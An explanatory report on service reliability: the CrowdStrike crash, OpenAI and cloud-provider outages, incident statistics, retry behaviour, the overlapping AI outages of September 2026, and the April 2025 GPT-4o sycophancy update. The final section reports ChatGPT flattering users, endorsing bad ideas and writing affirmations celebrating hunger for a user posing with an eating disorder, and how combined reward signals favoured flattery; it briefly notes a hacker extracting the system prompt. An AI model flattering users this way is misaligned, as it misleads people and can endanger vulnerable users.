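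CrowdStrike says the Channel File 291 failure cannot happen again, and the repairs to the build tools, the interpreter and the validator make that credible. The next serious fault will probably be a different one. The most useful changes against it are testing every new rule and releasing updates in stages, because neither requires anyone to predict what will go wrong.

Customers can now also decide when and where their machines receive new content, which in July they could do only for sensor versions. A machine that waits for new detection rules cannot detect the newest attacks until those rules arrive. A hospital might accept that risk for the computers in its operating theatres and still want immediate updates on its office laptops.

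### Security software and the Windows kernel since 2024

Falcon could have been designed differently even without any change to Windows. In its July 2024 analysis, Microsoft recommended that security companies keep a minimal sensor in the kernel to collect data and enforce decisions, and do the rest in user mode, including parsing content, the task that failed on 19 July. CrowdStrike answered in its root cause analysis that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver entirely. These positions are compatible, because a product may need some kernel code and still be able to read its detection rules outside the kernel.

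Microsoft met with security companies in September 2024 to discuss alternatives, and in November it announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to limit the damage that faulty software can do to Windows. It said it would require security companies to release updates gradually. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that some of these companies would get a private preview in July 2025 of a new system for running security products outside the kernel. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services* reported that Microsoft has also made quick machine recovery generally available. With this feature, a Windows computer that cannot start normally can enter recovery mode, connect to the network and download a fix, which would have spared many administrators their manual repairs in 2024.

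The new system, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026). Windows itself now monitors files, processes, the registry (its database of settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks internal resources. It passes relevant events to a user-mode security product, which can have Windows block them. If the product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has mechanisms to restore the system.

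Few customers have the platform yet. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products that use it by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to follow with Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft expects to have Defender in preview that same quarter, and products from ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI are due in the first half of 2027. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the move out of the kernel as partial, and CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu says that the platform will "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection.

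Specialists who spoke to Geller in March 2026 explained why a full move to user mode is difficult. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows design, said that user-mode software detects a new process only after it has started, which may be too late to stop a quick attack. The platform can block events, which partly addresses that objection. Yosifovich also warned that user mode is slower. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, pointed out that malware in user mode runs at the same level as the security product and can attack it directly. Windows offers some defences against such tampering, including protected processes, but ESET's Tony Anscombe thought a mixture of kernel and user-mode software was the most likely outcome.

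Anscombe also thought the crash would have been much less severe if the faulty part of Falcon had run in user mode. Windows could have shut that part down and restarted it while the rest of the computer kept working, and airlines could have kept checking in passengers. The faulty file would still have reached every online machine with a recent sensor, and the same protection could have failed on all of them at once. Staged release limits how many machines a bad file reaches.

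## Outages at a single model provider

After the CrowdStrike crash, customers had to repair their own machines, but an AI provider's customers can do little during an outage except wait for the provider to fix it. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such outages, both of which began with routine work on its servers rather than a new model.

### The monitoring service of December 2024

On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video generator Sora failed or worked badly for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces the outage to a new monitoring service that the company had installed to make its systems more reliable.

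OpenAI runs its software on hundreds of clusters, groups of servers managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a data plane, which serves customers, and a control plane, which engineers and software use to manage the cluster. The monitoring service made every server send demanding requests to the cluster's control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. If that work grows in proportion to the size of the cluster, a cluster with ten times as many servers gets ten times as many requests, each taking ten times as much work, for 100 times the load. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, because only clusters above a certain size failed.

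The data plane can mostly run without the control plane, but it depends on the control plane for DNS, the directory that services use to look up each other's addresses. Each server kept copies of recent addresses, which expired over about 20 minutes, so the clusters kept working for a while after their control planes failed. The rollout ran from 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. Pacific time, and customers first had trouble at 3:16, when it was almost complete. Releasing a change gradually helps only if faults appear before the next group of machines receives it.

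Engineers identified the cause at 3:16. To remove the monitoring service, they had to go through the control planes, which were too overloaded to respond. They shrank some clusters, gave the control planes more computing power and blocked new requests to them, all at once. The first cluster recovered at 4:36. Others took longer because many of their services tried to download what they needed at the same moment and hit resource limits. The last cluster recovered at 7:38.

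### The network fault of June 2025

At 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025, a daily automatic update restarted a network program on some of the GPU servers that run OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, the restart caused a conflict with another networking program on the same servers. The conflict deleted the routes the servers used to send data, which cut them off from the network.

The other servers kept working, so most requests still succeeded. About 5% failed at 1:45 a.m. Between 2 and 8 a.m. the error rate peaked at about 25% for the API and 35% for ChatGPT. Engineers received alerts immediately, but they had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers and had to reinstall the servers' software from a clean copy. They did not have an automated way to restart the remaining servers until 6:49 a.m., seven hours into the outage. The API recovered fully at 12:30 p.m. and everything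 else by 3 p.m., more than 15 hours after the update.

In both OpenAI outages, the fault also blocked the usual means of repair, much as the CrowdStrike file crashed computers before they could download its replacement. After the first outage, OpenAI promised emergency access to its control planes, but the second required a different emergency tool. OpenAI has since turned off automatic daily updates on its GPU servers.

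### What incident records show

Detailed accounts like these are rare. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers all 542 incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had posted by the end of August 2024, and only 6% of them included a postmortem. The median incident lasted 1.23 hours for OpenAI's API and 0.77 hours for Anthropic's, and the median time between incidents was about two days for each. At all three companies, more than 90% of incidents ended within ten hours.

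About 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its products in the study, while only 8% of OpenAI's affected all four of its products. Chu and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's products were less well isolated from one another.

The study found no correlation between outages at different companies and concluded that customers could use one provider as a backup for another, but its figures leave some doubt about this. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one, or 24%, compared with 11% of all days. The numbers are small, and both companies have more incidents on weekdays, so the overlap may be a coincidence. The study also relies on what the companies chose to report, and they seldom reported the cause.

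Two studies of Microsoft's internal records say more about causes. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. They read the records of severe incidents and sorted them by cause:

- infrastructure, such as worn-out GPUs and network faults (27.2%)
- wrong, missing or incompatible settings (24.5%)
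- bugs in code (21.5%)
- incorrect use by customers (14.1%)
- mistakes by operators (12.7%)

Engineers ended 15.2% of these incidents by reversing a recent change, and only 7.6% by writing new code. In 14.5%, the service returned a bad answer without reporting an error. In a broader set that included less severe incidents, people rather than automatic monitors discovered 38.3%, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI incidents took 72% longer on average to bring under control. This may be partly because the services were new, with almost half still in development or preview. Microsoft did not let the researchers publish the number of incidents or their actual duration.

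*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 high-severity incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. All involved inference, the process of running a trained model to answer requests.

| Category | Share of incidents | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted resources, crashes |
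| Infrastructure | 20% | Wrong deployment settings, faulty servers |
| Model configuration | 16% | Wrong or missing information attached to requests |
| Operations | 4% | Faulty rollouts, alerts or traffic routing |

Timeouts and exhausted resources in the inference engine account for about two-fifths of the 156 incidents. These are often signs of too much demand, so many provider outages may start without anyone changing anything. Almost half of the incidents needed only monitoring.

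The study found that 96% of incidents affected only one endpoint. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's company-wide outages, but the selection of incidents may explain the difference. Microsoft grades severity from 0, the most critical, to 4, and the study covers only grades 2 and 2.5. Failures across many endpoints would probably be graded 0 or 1, and the study excludes any incidents of those grades that occurred in those months.

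*AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry from the University of Cambridge, covers more companies and a more recent period. It lists 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services between January 2025 and October 2026. When companies that build their own models gave a cause for a disruption, it was a problem at a cloud supplier in 27% of cases, a new deployment or changed setting in 20%, and overload in 19%. These shares rest on a small and possibly unusual sample, because 95% of the companies' reports gave no cause.

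### Availability figures

Providers usually summarise their record as availability, the percentage of time that a service works. 99% availability means 88 hours of downtime a year, 99.9% means 8.8 hours, and 99.99% means 53 minutes. For December 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI reported 99.99% for its APIs and 99.91% for ChatGPT.

An individual customer may have much worse availability than OpenAI's figures show. Those figures are averages over all models, types of error and subscription levels, so a serious fault in one model may hardly affect them. According to Chu and colleagues, OpenAI also counts each minute of a partial outage as 0.3 minutes. By that method, Anthropic's API was available 99.92% of the time between July 2023 and August 2024. Counting partial outages in full lowers this to 99.72%, which more than triples the downtime.

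| Service and period | Method | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs, December 2025 to March 2026 | OpenAI's availability figure | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT, December 2025 to March 2026 | OpenAI's availability figure | 7.9 |
| OpenAI API, February 2021 to August 2024 | Partial outages at 0.3 | 16 |
| OpenAI API, February 2021 to August 2024 | Partial outages in full | 37 |
| Anthropic API, July 2023 to August 2024 | Partial outages at 0.3 | 7 |
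| Anthropic API, July 2023 to August 2024 | Partial outages in full | 24 |
| OpenAI developer services, January 2025 to October 2026 | Total length of reported incidents | 486 |
| Anthropic developer services, January 2025 to October 2026 | Total length of reported incidents | 459 |
| Google developer services, January 2025 to October 2026 | Total length of reported incidents | 119 |

The last three rows, which use Wu's registry, are much higher because they count every hour of an incident in full, even if it affected few customers. They include only incidents lasting one to 24 hours. Companies that report small problems also get higher totals, so Google's lower total doesn't prove its service is more reliable.

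User complaints suggest that disruption has become more common. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes Ookla's analysis of reports to Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Ookla counted the days on which an AI app received more than ten times its median number of reports. Across four major apps, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Some of the increase may come from user growth, since more users send more reports about the same fault.

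### Interrupted tasks and half-finished actions

Counting a partial outage as 0.3 of a full one is reasonable for someone who sends single requests, because about 25% of API requests failed at the June 2025 peak. But it understates the effect on an agent that needs many requests for one task. If each request has an independent 25% chance of failing and the agent gives up at the first failure, a 20-request task succeeds only 0.3% of the time. With a 5% error rate, it succeeds 36% of the time.

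An outage can also leave a task half finished. Suppose the insurer's agent approves a payment, and the API fails before the agent can close the claim. If the agent later restarts from the beginning, it may approve the payment twice. The insurer can avoid this by saving the agent's progress before and after each such action. It can also give every payment a unique number, so that the payment system ignores a repeat. Chu and colleagues argue that provider failures are far enough apart for programs to save their progress only occasionally. Occasional saves limit lost work, but an action such as a payment must be recorded every time.

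Timeouts create a similar problem inside the provider. Ranganathan and colleagues describe long requests where the customer received a timeout error but the model went on to finish the answer. If the customer tries again, the provider does the same work twice. Microsoft reduced these errors with measures such as streaming, which sends an answer in pieces to keep the connection active. One customer's timeout rate fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March.

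### Retry surges

Many programs automatically resend failed requests, which can work very well during a partial outage. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance of failing, allowing up to three retries per request raises the success rate of a task that needs 20 requests from 0.3% to 92%. But the retries add a third to the provider's traffic when it is already short of working servers. In a total outage every attempt fails, so three retries per request quadruple the traffic.

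Retries can keep a service down after the original fault is gone. Suppose a provider can complete 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. When it comes back from an outage, 1,000 agents are waiting to resend a request. The provider has to reject the requests it cannot complete, and each rejection takes 5% as much work as completing a request.

If every waiting agent retries once a second, the provider receives 1,080 requests per second. Rejecting most of them uses about half of its capacity, so it completes only 48 per second. Since 80 new requests arrive every second, the number of waiting agents grows by 32 a second and the service never recovers. That number shrinks only if the provider receives fewer than 480 requests per second in total.

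Longer waits between retries do not prevent overload on their own. If 1,000 agents fail at the same moment and each waits exactly 32 seconds, they all retry together. The provider is then overloaded for one second in every 32 and has spare capacity for the other 31.

Random waits spread the retries out. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to 32 seconds, the average wait is 16 seconds and the provider receives about 63 retries per second. The 80 new requests per second bring the total to about 143, of which the provider completes 98. The backlog shrinks by 18 agents per second at first, and more than 90% of it clears within a minute.

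| Wait before each retry | Requests in the busiest second | Completed in that second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,080 at first, then rising | 48, then falling | Backlog grows every second |
| Exactly 32 seconds | 1,080 at first, then rising | 48, then falling | Backlog grows with each wave |
| Random, up to 32 seconds | 143 | 98 | Backlog mostly clears within a minute |

Before each retry, a program waits a random time up to a limit, which often starts at about one second and doubles after each failure. Starting low avoids a long wait when the fault is brief. Doubling is useful because the program has no information about how many others are waiting. In this example, a limit of eight seconds is enough for 1,000 agents to start clearing the backlog, but 10,000 agents would need a limit of 64 seconds.

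The provider can help by capping the length of its request queue and limiting how fast each customer can send requests, as Microsoft did when bursts of traffic overloaded some of its models. Surges can also come from the provider's own services, not just from customers' retries. In December 2024, simultaneous downloads by OpenAI's own services slowed its recovery.

### Effects on customers' work

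OpenAI's two accounts and the three incident studies do not name any business or public service that had to stop work during an outage. Wu measured the effect on one group of users, cryptocurrency traders, whose new trading programs and trades appear on public ledgers.

Wu estimates that on the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders releasing a new trading program on the Ethereum network falls to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval: 49% to 92%). The number is similarly low two days later. Over four days the total is about 15% lower than usual, so traders make up only some of the delay. Programs already in use kept trading at their normal rate. They run without a hosted model because they have to react within milliseconds, and a hosted model takes seconds to answer.

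The ledgers do not show which traders use AI tools, so the link to the outages is indirect. The link also depends on which outages are included. In Wu's hour-by-hour analysis, releases on Ethereum fell to 68% of normal during outages at OpenAI alone. When Wu included outages at all 17 model developers, the estimate was 96%, with an interval of 67% to 138%, which is consistent with no effect.

People who have learned from an AI tool may also cope without it for a while. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. The insurer's agent can't work without the model, because it needs it for every claim. After the outages of 3 September 2026, Notebookcheck recommended keeping a small model on local hardware for when a provider is unreachable. Such a model is less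 capable than the large hosted ones, but it might be good enough to pick out urgent claims for a human adjuster.

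## Infrastructure shared by competing AI services

A backup provider helps only if it keeps working when the first provider fails. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within the same few hours. Walker reported in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

Rival services can fail together because they share a supplier that their customers never deal with, such as a data centre or a network company. Shared suppliers are known to have caused three outages in 2025. The evidence points to a shared cause for the Claude and Grok outages on 3 September 2026, though neither company has confirmed one. The evidence that ChatGPT was affected by the same cause is much weaker.

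### The outages of 3 September 2026

The times below are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York and seven ahead of San Francisco.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Routing fixed at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |
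| Gemini (unconfirmed) | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | None |

Claude's outage was partial. At 13:50 Anthropic posted what it called an "exhaustive list" of affected models, preserved in Pulsetic's copy of the company's notices, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The list includes Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos 5 and 5.1, and Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5, but no Sonnet or Haiku models, so an insurer whose claims agent ran on Sonnet should have noticed nothing. By 15:25, according to Anthropic, only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had trouble. But at 16:06 it announced a fix for Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, so it is unclear exactly when each model recovered.

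The outage affected the website, mobile apps and API of Grok, which is made by SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), as well as the version built into the social network X. It hit both the eastern and western US regions that serve the API, so switching between them would probably have helped little. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok's failure the earliest, but the times it gives put Claude's about seven minutes before. Companies can take several minutes to notice a fault, so the true order is uncertain.

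Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error at OpenAI kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex for 34 minutes, and that a second period of errors followed. OpenAI opened a notice at 14:58 and announced a mitigation at 15:50, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The notice covers only ChatGPT and Codex, so programs that call OpenAI's models through the API may have kept working.

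*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) counts 93 minutes when all three services had problems at once. That figure treats OpenAI's incident as continuous until Claude recovered at 16:16. If only the routing error counts, the overlap was 34 minutes.

*Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) cites an Ars Technica report that user complaints about Gemini and API failures seen by outside monitors rose sharply for about half an hour. Google never confirmed a fault, and its public service history lists no Gemini incident that day.

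### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

Once Grok was working again, SpaceXAI apologised to its users and to "our impacted compute partners" for the outage in Memphis. It did not name the partners or disclose the cause, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs the company, said it was taking steps to prevent a repeat.

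Anthropic, one of SpaceXAI's largest known partners, agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. The site has more than 220,000 GPUs, according to the company announcement quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that these are equivalent to about 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The announcement said Anthropic would use the GPUs to improve capacity, which suggests that at least some of them serve customers. If Anthropic used the site only to train new models, an outage there would not interrupt Claude.

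Willison (2026) quotes the terms of Anthropic's computing agreements from a filing by SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent company. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a reduced fee in the first two months, and either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Willison also records Musk's statement that the company reserves the right to reclaim the capacity. Anthropic therefore depends on a competitor for part of its computing power, and a customer who uses Claude and Grok to back each other up should assume that some failures will affect both services (a β above zero in the beta-factor model).

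The lease doesn't fully explain the outages. If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, a fault confined to that site should not have stopped Grok. Musk says SpaceXAI had moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, before the lease. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives a less flattering account, based on a Bloomberg report, in which SpaceX had trouble with delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and with the site's mixture of chip generations. Both accounts suggest that SpaceXAI had little use for Colossus 1 itself.

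A fault at Colossus 2 could have affected both services, because Anthropic's agreements also cover capacity there, according to SpaceX's filing. A fault in something the two sites share could also have affected both. A power failure is less likely, since Cleanview describes separate supplies. Colossus 1 draws on the local grid, while Colossus 2 gets at least some of its electricity from a plant in nearby Southaven. A fault in shared networking or control software could more easily have affected both. SpaceXAI hasn't said which site failed or where it runs Grok.

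It is also unconfirmed that Anthropic was one of the affected partners. SpaceX has computing deals with Google, Reflection AI and Cursor as well, according to ZURB's *SpaceX now rents AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Anthropic said only that it had an "infrastructure issue" and did not identify an outside supplier.

### Shared compute, displaced users or coincidence

The overlap has three main explanations. The services may have shared computing equipment, users may have left one failed service and overloaded the next, or the timing may have been a coincidence. Different explanations may apply to different services.

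How surprising it is for two AI services to fail at once depends on what counts as an outage. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports 90-day availability of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If their failures were independent, both would be down together for only about 11 minutes a year. But IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) counts the full duration of every reported incident, which gives Anthropic 282 hours of incidents and OpenAI 80 in a 672-hour month. At those rates, independent incidents could overlap for as much as 34 hours a month.

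A better test is how likely the other companies' incidents were to begin during Grok's outage by chance. OpenAI had 23 incidents in February. At that rate, the chance of at least one beginning during a 3-hour, 37-minute outage like Grok's is about 12%. If incidents are three times as common on weekday mornings, the chance is about 31%. The overlap with ChatGPT could easily be a coincidence.

Coincidence is a weaker explanation for Claude and Grok. Anthropic had 16 major incidents in February, so the chance of one beginning within seven minutes of the start of a Grok outage is about 1 in 180. Tripling the incident rate to allow for weekday mornings raises the chance to 1 in 60. These figures are rough, and they overstate the case for a link because people calculate such odds only after noticing a coincidence. Still, the two companies already had a business connection, and SpaceXAI said that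 its partners had been hit.

Other evidence about Claude is ambiguous. The loss of one data centre could explain why Sonnet and Haiku kept working, if they ran elsewhere, but so could a software fault that affected only certain models. A machine-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) mentions "Overloaded" errors, which could result from a loss of servers or a surge in demand. The length of the outage is weak evidence of its cause, because Claude had another outage of almost three hours on 24 August, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026).

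The Memphis outage probably didn't cause ChatGPT's errors. OpenAI isn't a known customer for SpaceX's computing power. ChatGPT's errors began more than an hour after Grok's, and OpenAI fixed the routing error almost two hours before Grok recovered.

Tauschek raises the possibility that traffic from failed services strained the others. ChatGPT's trouble began after Claude and Grok had failed, which fits this explanation. OpenAI didn't mention heavy demand, but a surge could still have contributed if the company rerouted requests to cope with it and made a mistake. The delay of more than an hour counts somewhat against the idea, because programs with automatic failover would have switched within seconds or minutes.

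Users displaced from other services are a better explanation for Gemini's problems. Reports of trouble with Gemini ran from about 14:45 to 15:15, almost exactly the period of ChatGPT's routing error. Claude and Grok were already having problems, so Gemini was an obvious place for ChatGPT's users to go. The timing would also fit a network fault that affected both services. Some people may have blamed the wrong product, but that would not explain the API failures.

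The companies' own records could settle most of these questions. Anthropic's records would show whether the failed requests had all gone to machines in Memphis. OpenAI's would show whether traffic rose after 13:23, and what changed in its routing at 14:43. Outsiders could also check whether the same Claude models kept working on Amazon's or Google's cloud while Anthropic's own API failed. If they did, the fault was probably in capacity that Anthropic manages itself rather than in the models. When Tauschek reviewed the outages, none of the three companies had published a detailed explanation, and none appears to have done so since.

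### Google Cloud, Amazon and Cloudflare in 2025

The causes of three large outages in 2025 are much better known. All three disrupted AI services, though none began at an AI company.

On 12 June 2025, Google updated a quota policy, which limits how much of a service customers can use. The new policy contained blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Tauschek recounts that the policy triggered a defect in Service Control, a layer of software that Google's APIs depend on. Many of those APIs returned errors for about three hours.

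The failure also reached Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for other companies' websites. Several Cloudflare products use its storage service, Workers KV, part of which relied on an outside supplier that failed during the Google outage. One of those products, Workers AI, runs AI models for Cloudflare's customers and was impaired for 2 hours and 28 minutes, along with Cloudflare's login and security products. Cloudflare's core delivery network stayed online.

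A company that had chosen Workers AI as a backup for a model on Google's cloud could therefore have lost both. It would have had contracts with two suppliers, and would have found the connection only by looking closely at Cloudflare's storage. Chu and colleagues found that outages at different AI companies were uncorrelated, but their analysis could miss links like this one. Their data also ended in August 2024, and links between suppliers change. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, for example, began almost two years later.

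Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 began in an automated system that maintains DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service. The system had a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The flaw emptied DynamoDB's address record for us-east-1, Amazon's region in Northern Virginia, so other programs could no longer find the database there.

Many of Amazon's other services depend on DynamoDB, so the failure spread to the systems that start new servers, distribute traffic and check users' identities. DynamoDB recovered well before these systems, which were slowed by a backlog of work and unstable results from automatic health checks. The incident lasted more than 14 hours. The disrupted services included ChatGPT, Slack, Snapchat and some of Amazon's own products.

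On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file used by Bot Management, its product for distinguishing automated visitors from people. Cloudflare sent the file throughout its network, where it caused the software that processes traffic to fail. The main disruption lasted just over three hours, and full recovery took almost six. Many people could not reach services including ChatGPT and Claude. Their models could be running normally, but requests had to pass through Cloudflare first.

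Amazon's fault stayed in one region, us-east-1 in Virginia, so a service that could run entirely from another region had a good chance of staying up. But a service may run its main programs elsewhere and still need us-east-1 for something small, such as checking a login. Netflix avoided this problem when Amazon's S3 storage service failed in the same part of Virginia in February 2017. According to Tauschek, Netflix remained available because its engineers had designed it to tolerate the failure of individual components.

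Running in several regions helped much less against the Google and Cloudflare faults, because the faulty data went to every region. Only customers that did not need the failed service, or could bypass it, were safe. For example, a website that could route visitors around Cloudflare could stay online, but it would lose Cloudflare's protection against attacks during the bypass.

### Configuration data and code

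The immediate trigger of both the Google outage and the November Cloudflare outage was configuration data, which adjusts what a program does, rather than new code. The data exposed a weakness in software that was already running, as CrowdStrike's content file did in 2024.

Google released the defective version of Service Control one region at a time, but this did not expose the fault because no policy had yet used the faulty code. The policy that did use it was configuration data, which reached every region within seconds, so the gradual release of the code offered no protection.

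Google and Cloudflare both had reasons to distribute data quickly. A customer that exceeds its quota in one region should not be able to carry on in another, and a bot filter becomes less useful as attackers change their methods. Those reasons justify sending some updates within minutes, but not without checks. A test for blank fields would have blocked Google's policy, and a limit on file size would have blocked Cloudflare's file, provided that the program kept using the previous file when it rejected the new one.

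It is less certain that configuration data generally gets fewer checks than code. Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on a database, and an automatic process then produced a larger, faulty file. To catch the problem, someone reviewing the permission change would have had to know that the file depended on it. A check on the finished file would have helped, but more review of hand-written configuration might not have.

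Amazon's outage only partly fits the pattern. The empty record was also data, but a flaw in the automation produced it, and nobody had chosen to distribute it. Releasing configuration as slowly as code would not have removed the race condition. A rule against publishing an empty address record for a working service could have prevented this failure and would hardly have delayed legitimate changes.

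## The ChatGPT sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. ChatGPT otherwise ran normally, so there was no outage to alert users to the problem. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April, after users complained.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the incident. On 2 May 2025, the company published a much fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

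### Flattering and harmful answers

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes sycophancy as a language model's tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accurate information. OpenAI found that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. An answer can do all of that without saying anything false, so a test of factual accuracy could easily miss it.

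When Goldman asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". When another user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The cafe example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some answers were dangerous. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

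People chose these examples because they were striking, so they show how bad the answers could be but not how common such answers were. Neither of OpenAI's explanations includes a measurement of how much more sycophantic the new version was than the old one.

### Release and rollback

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release reaches all users; chief executive Sam Altman announces a better "personality" |
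| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors early use and decides that the model is not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman says that free users have the old version back and paying users will have it later that day |

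OpenAI could change the system prompt quickly because it is part of the product layer, not the model. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the text before and after the change. Goldman reports that in Pliny's version, the old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". But The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin's view that training puts sycophancy into a model's weights, where instructions cannot simply switch it off.

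OpenAI therefore went back to an earlier version of the model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, employees called the faulty version HH, and its replacement was a version from late March called GG. OpenAI says it spread the switch over about a day to keep the service stable.

GG had the problem too. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

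Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. They describe such conversations throughout the spring and summer of 2025, and Altman had received puzzling emails from enthralled users in March. The April update, HH, was in use for less than a week, so it cannot account for the whole pattern.

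### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a very large body of text. It first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight that determines how much it counts.

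The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks the model for its opinion of a weak business plan, and it can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.7, because people tend to like praise. Another new signal, which rewards drawing on earlier chats, scores them 0.5 and 0.7. The total score is the weighted average of the three.

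| Weights in the invented example | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary 0.7, thumbs 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Primary 0.7, earlier chats 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Primary 0.4, thumbs 0.3, earlier chats 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

An engineer who tested either new signal alone would see that the frank answer still scored higher. With both signals added, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the primary signal favours the frank one by as much as before. Training repeats this kind of comparison over many prompts, so even a small lead can change how the model usually answers. OpenAI has not published the real weights of its reward signals, and its changes to memory and data may not have acted through reward signals at all.

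Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour flattery partly because users click soon after reading an answer. Someone who gets encouragement for a bad plan may click thumbs-up today and lose money on it a year later, but the reward signal records only the click. OpenAI conceded in its first explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

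It is less clear how new this use of thumbs data was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post of the same name, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed never to have used the data this way before. But in its first explanation, OpenAI described learning from thumbs data as part of how it normally shapes its models, so the April update may have changed only how it learned from that data.

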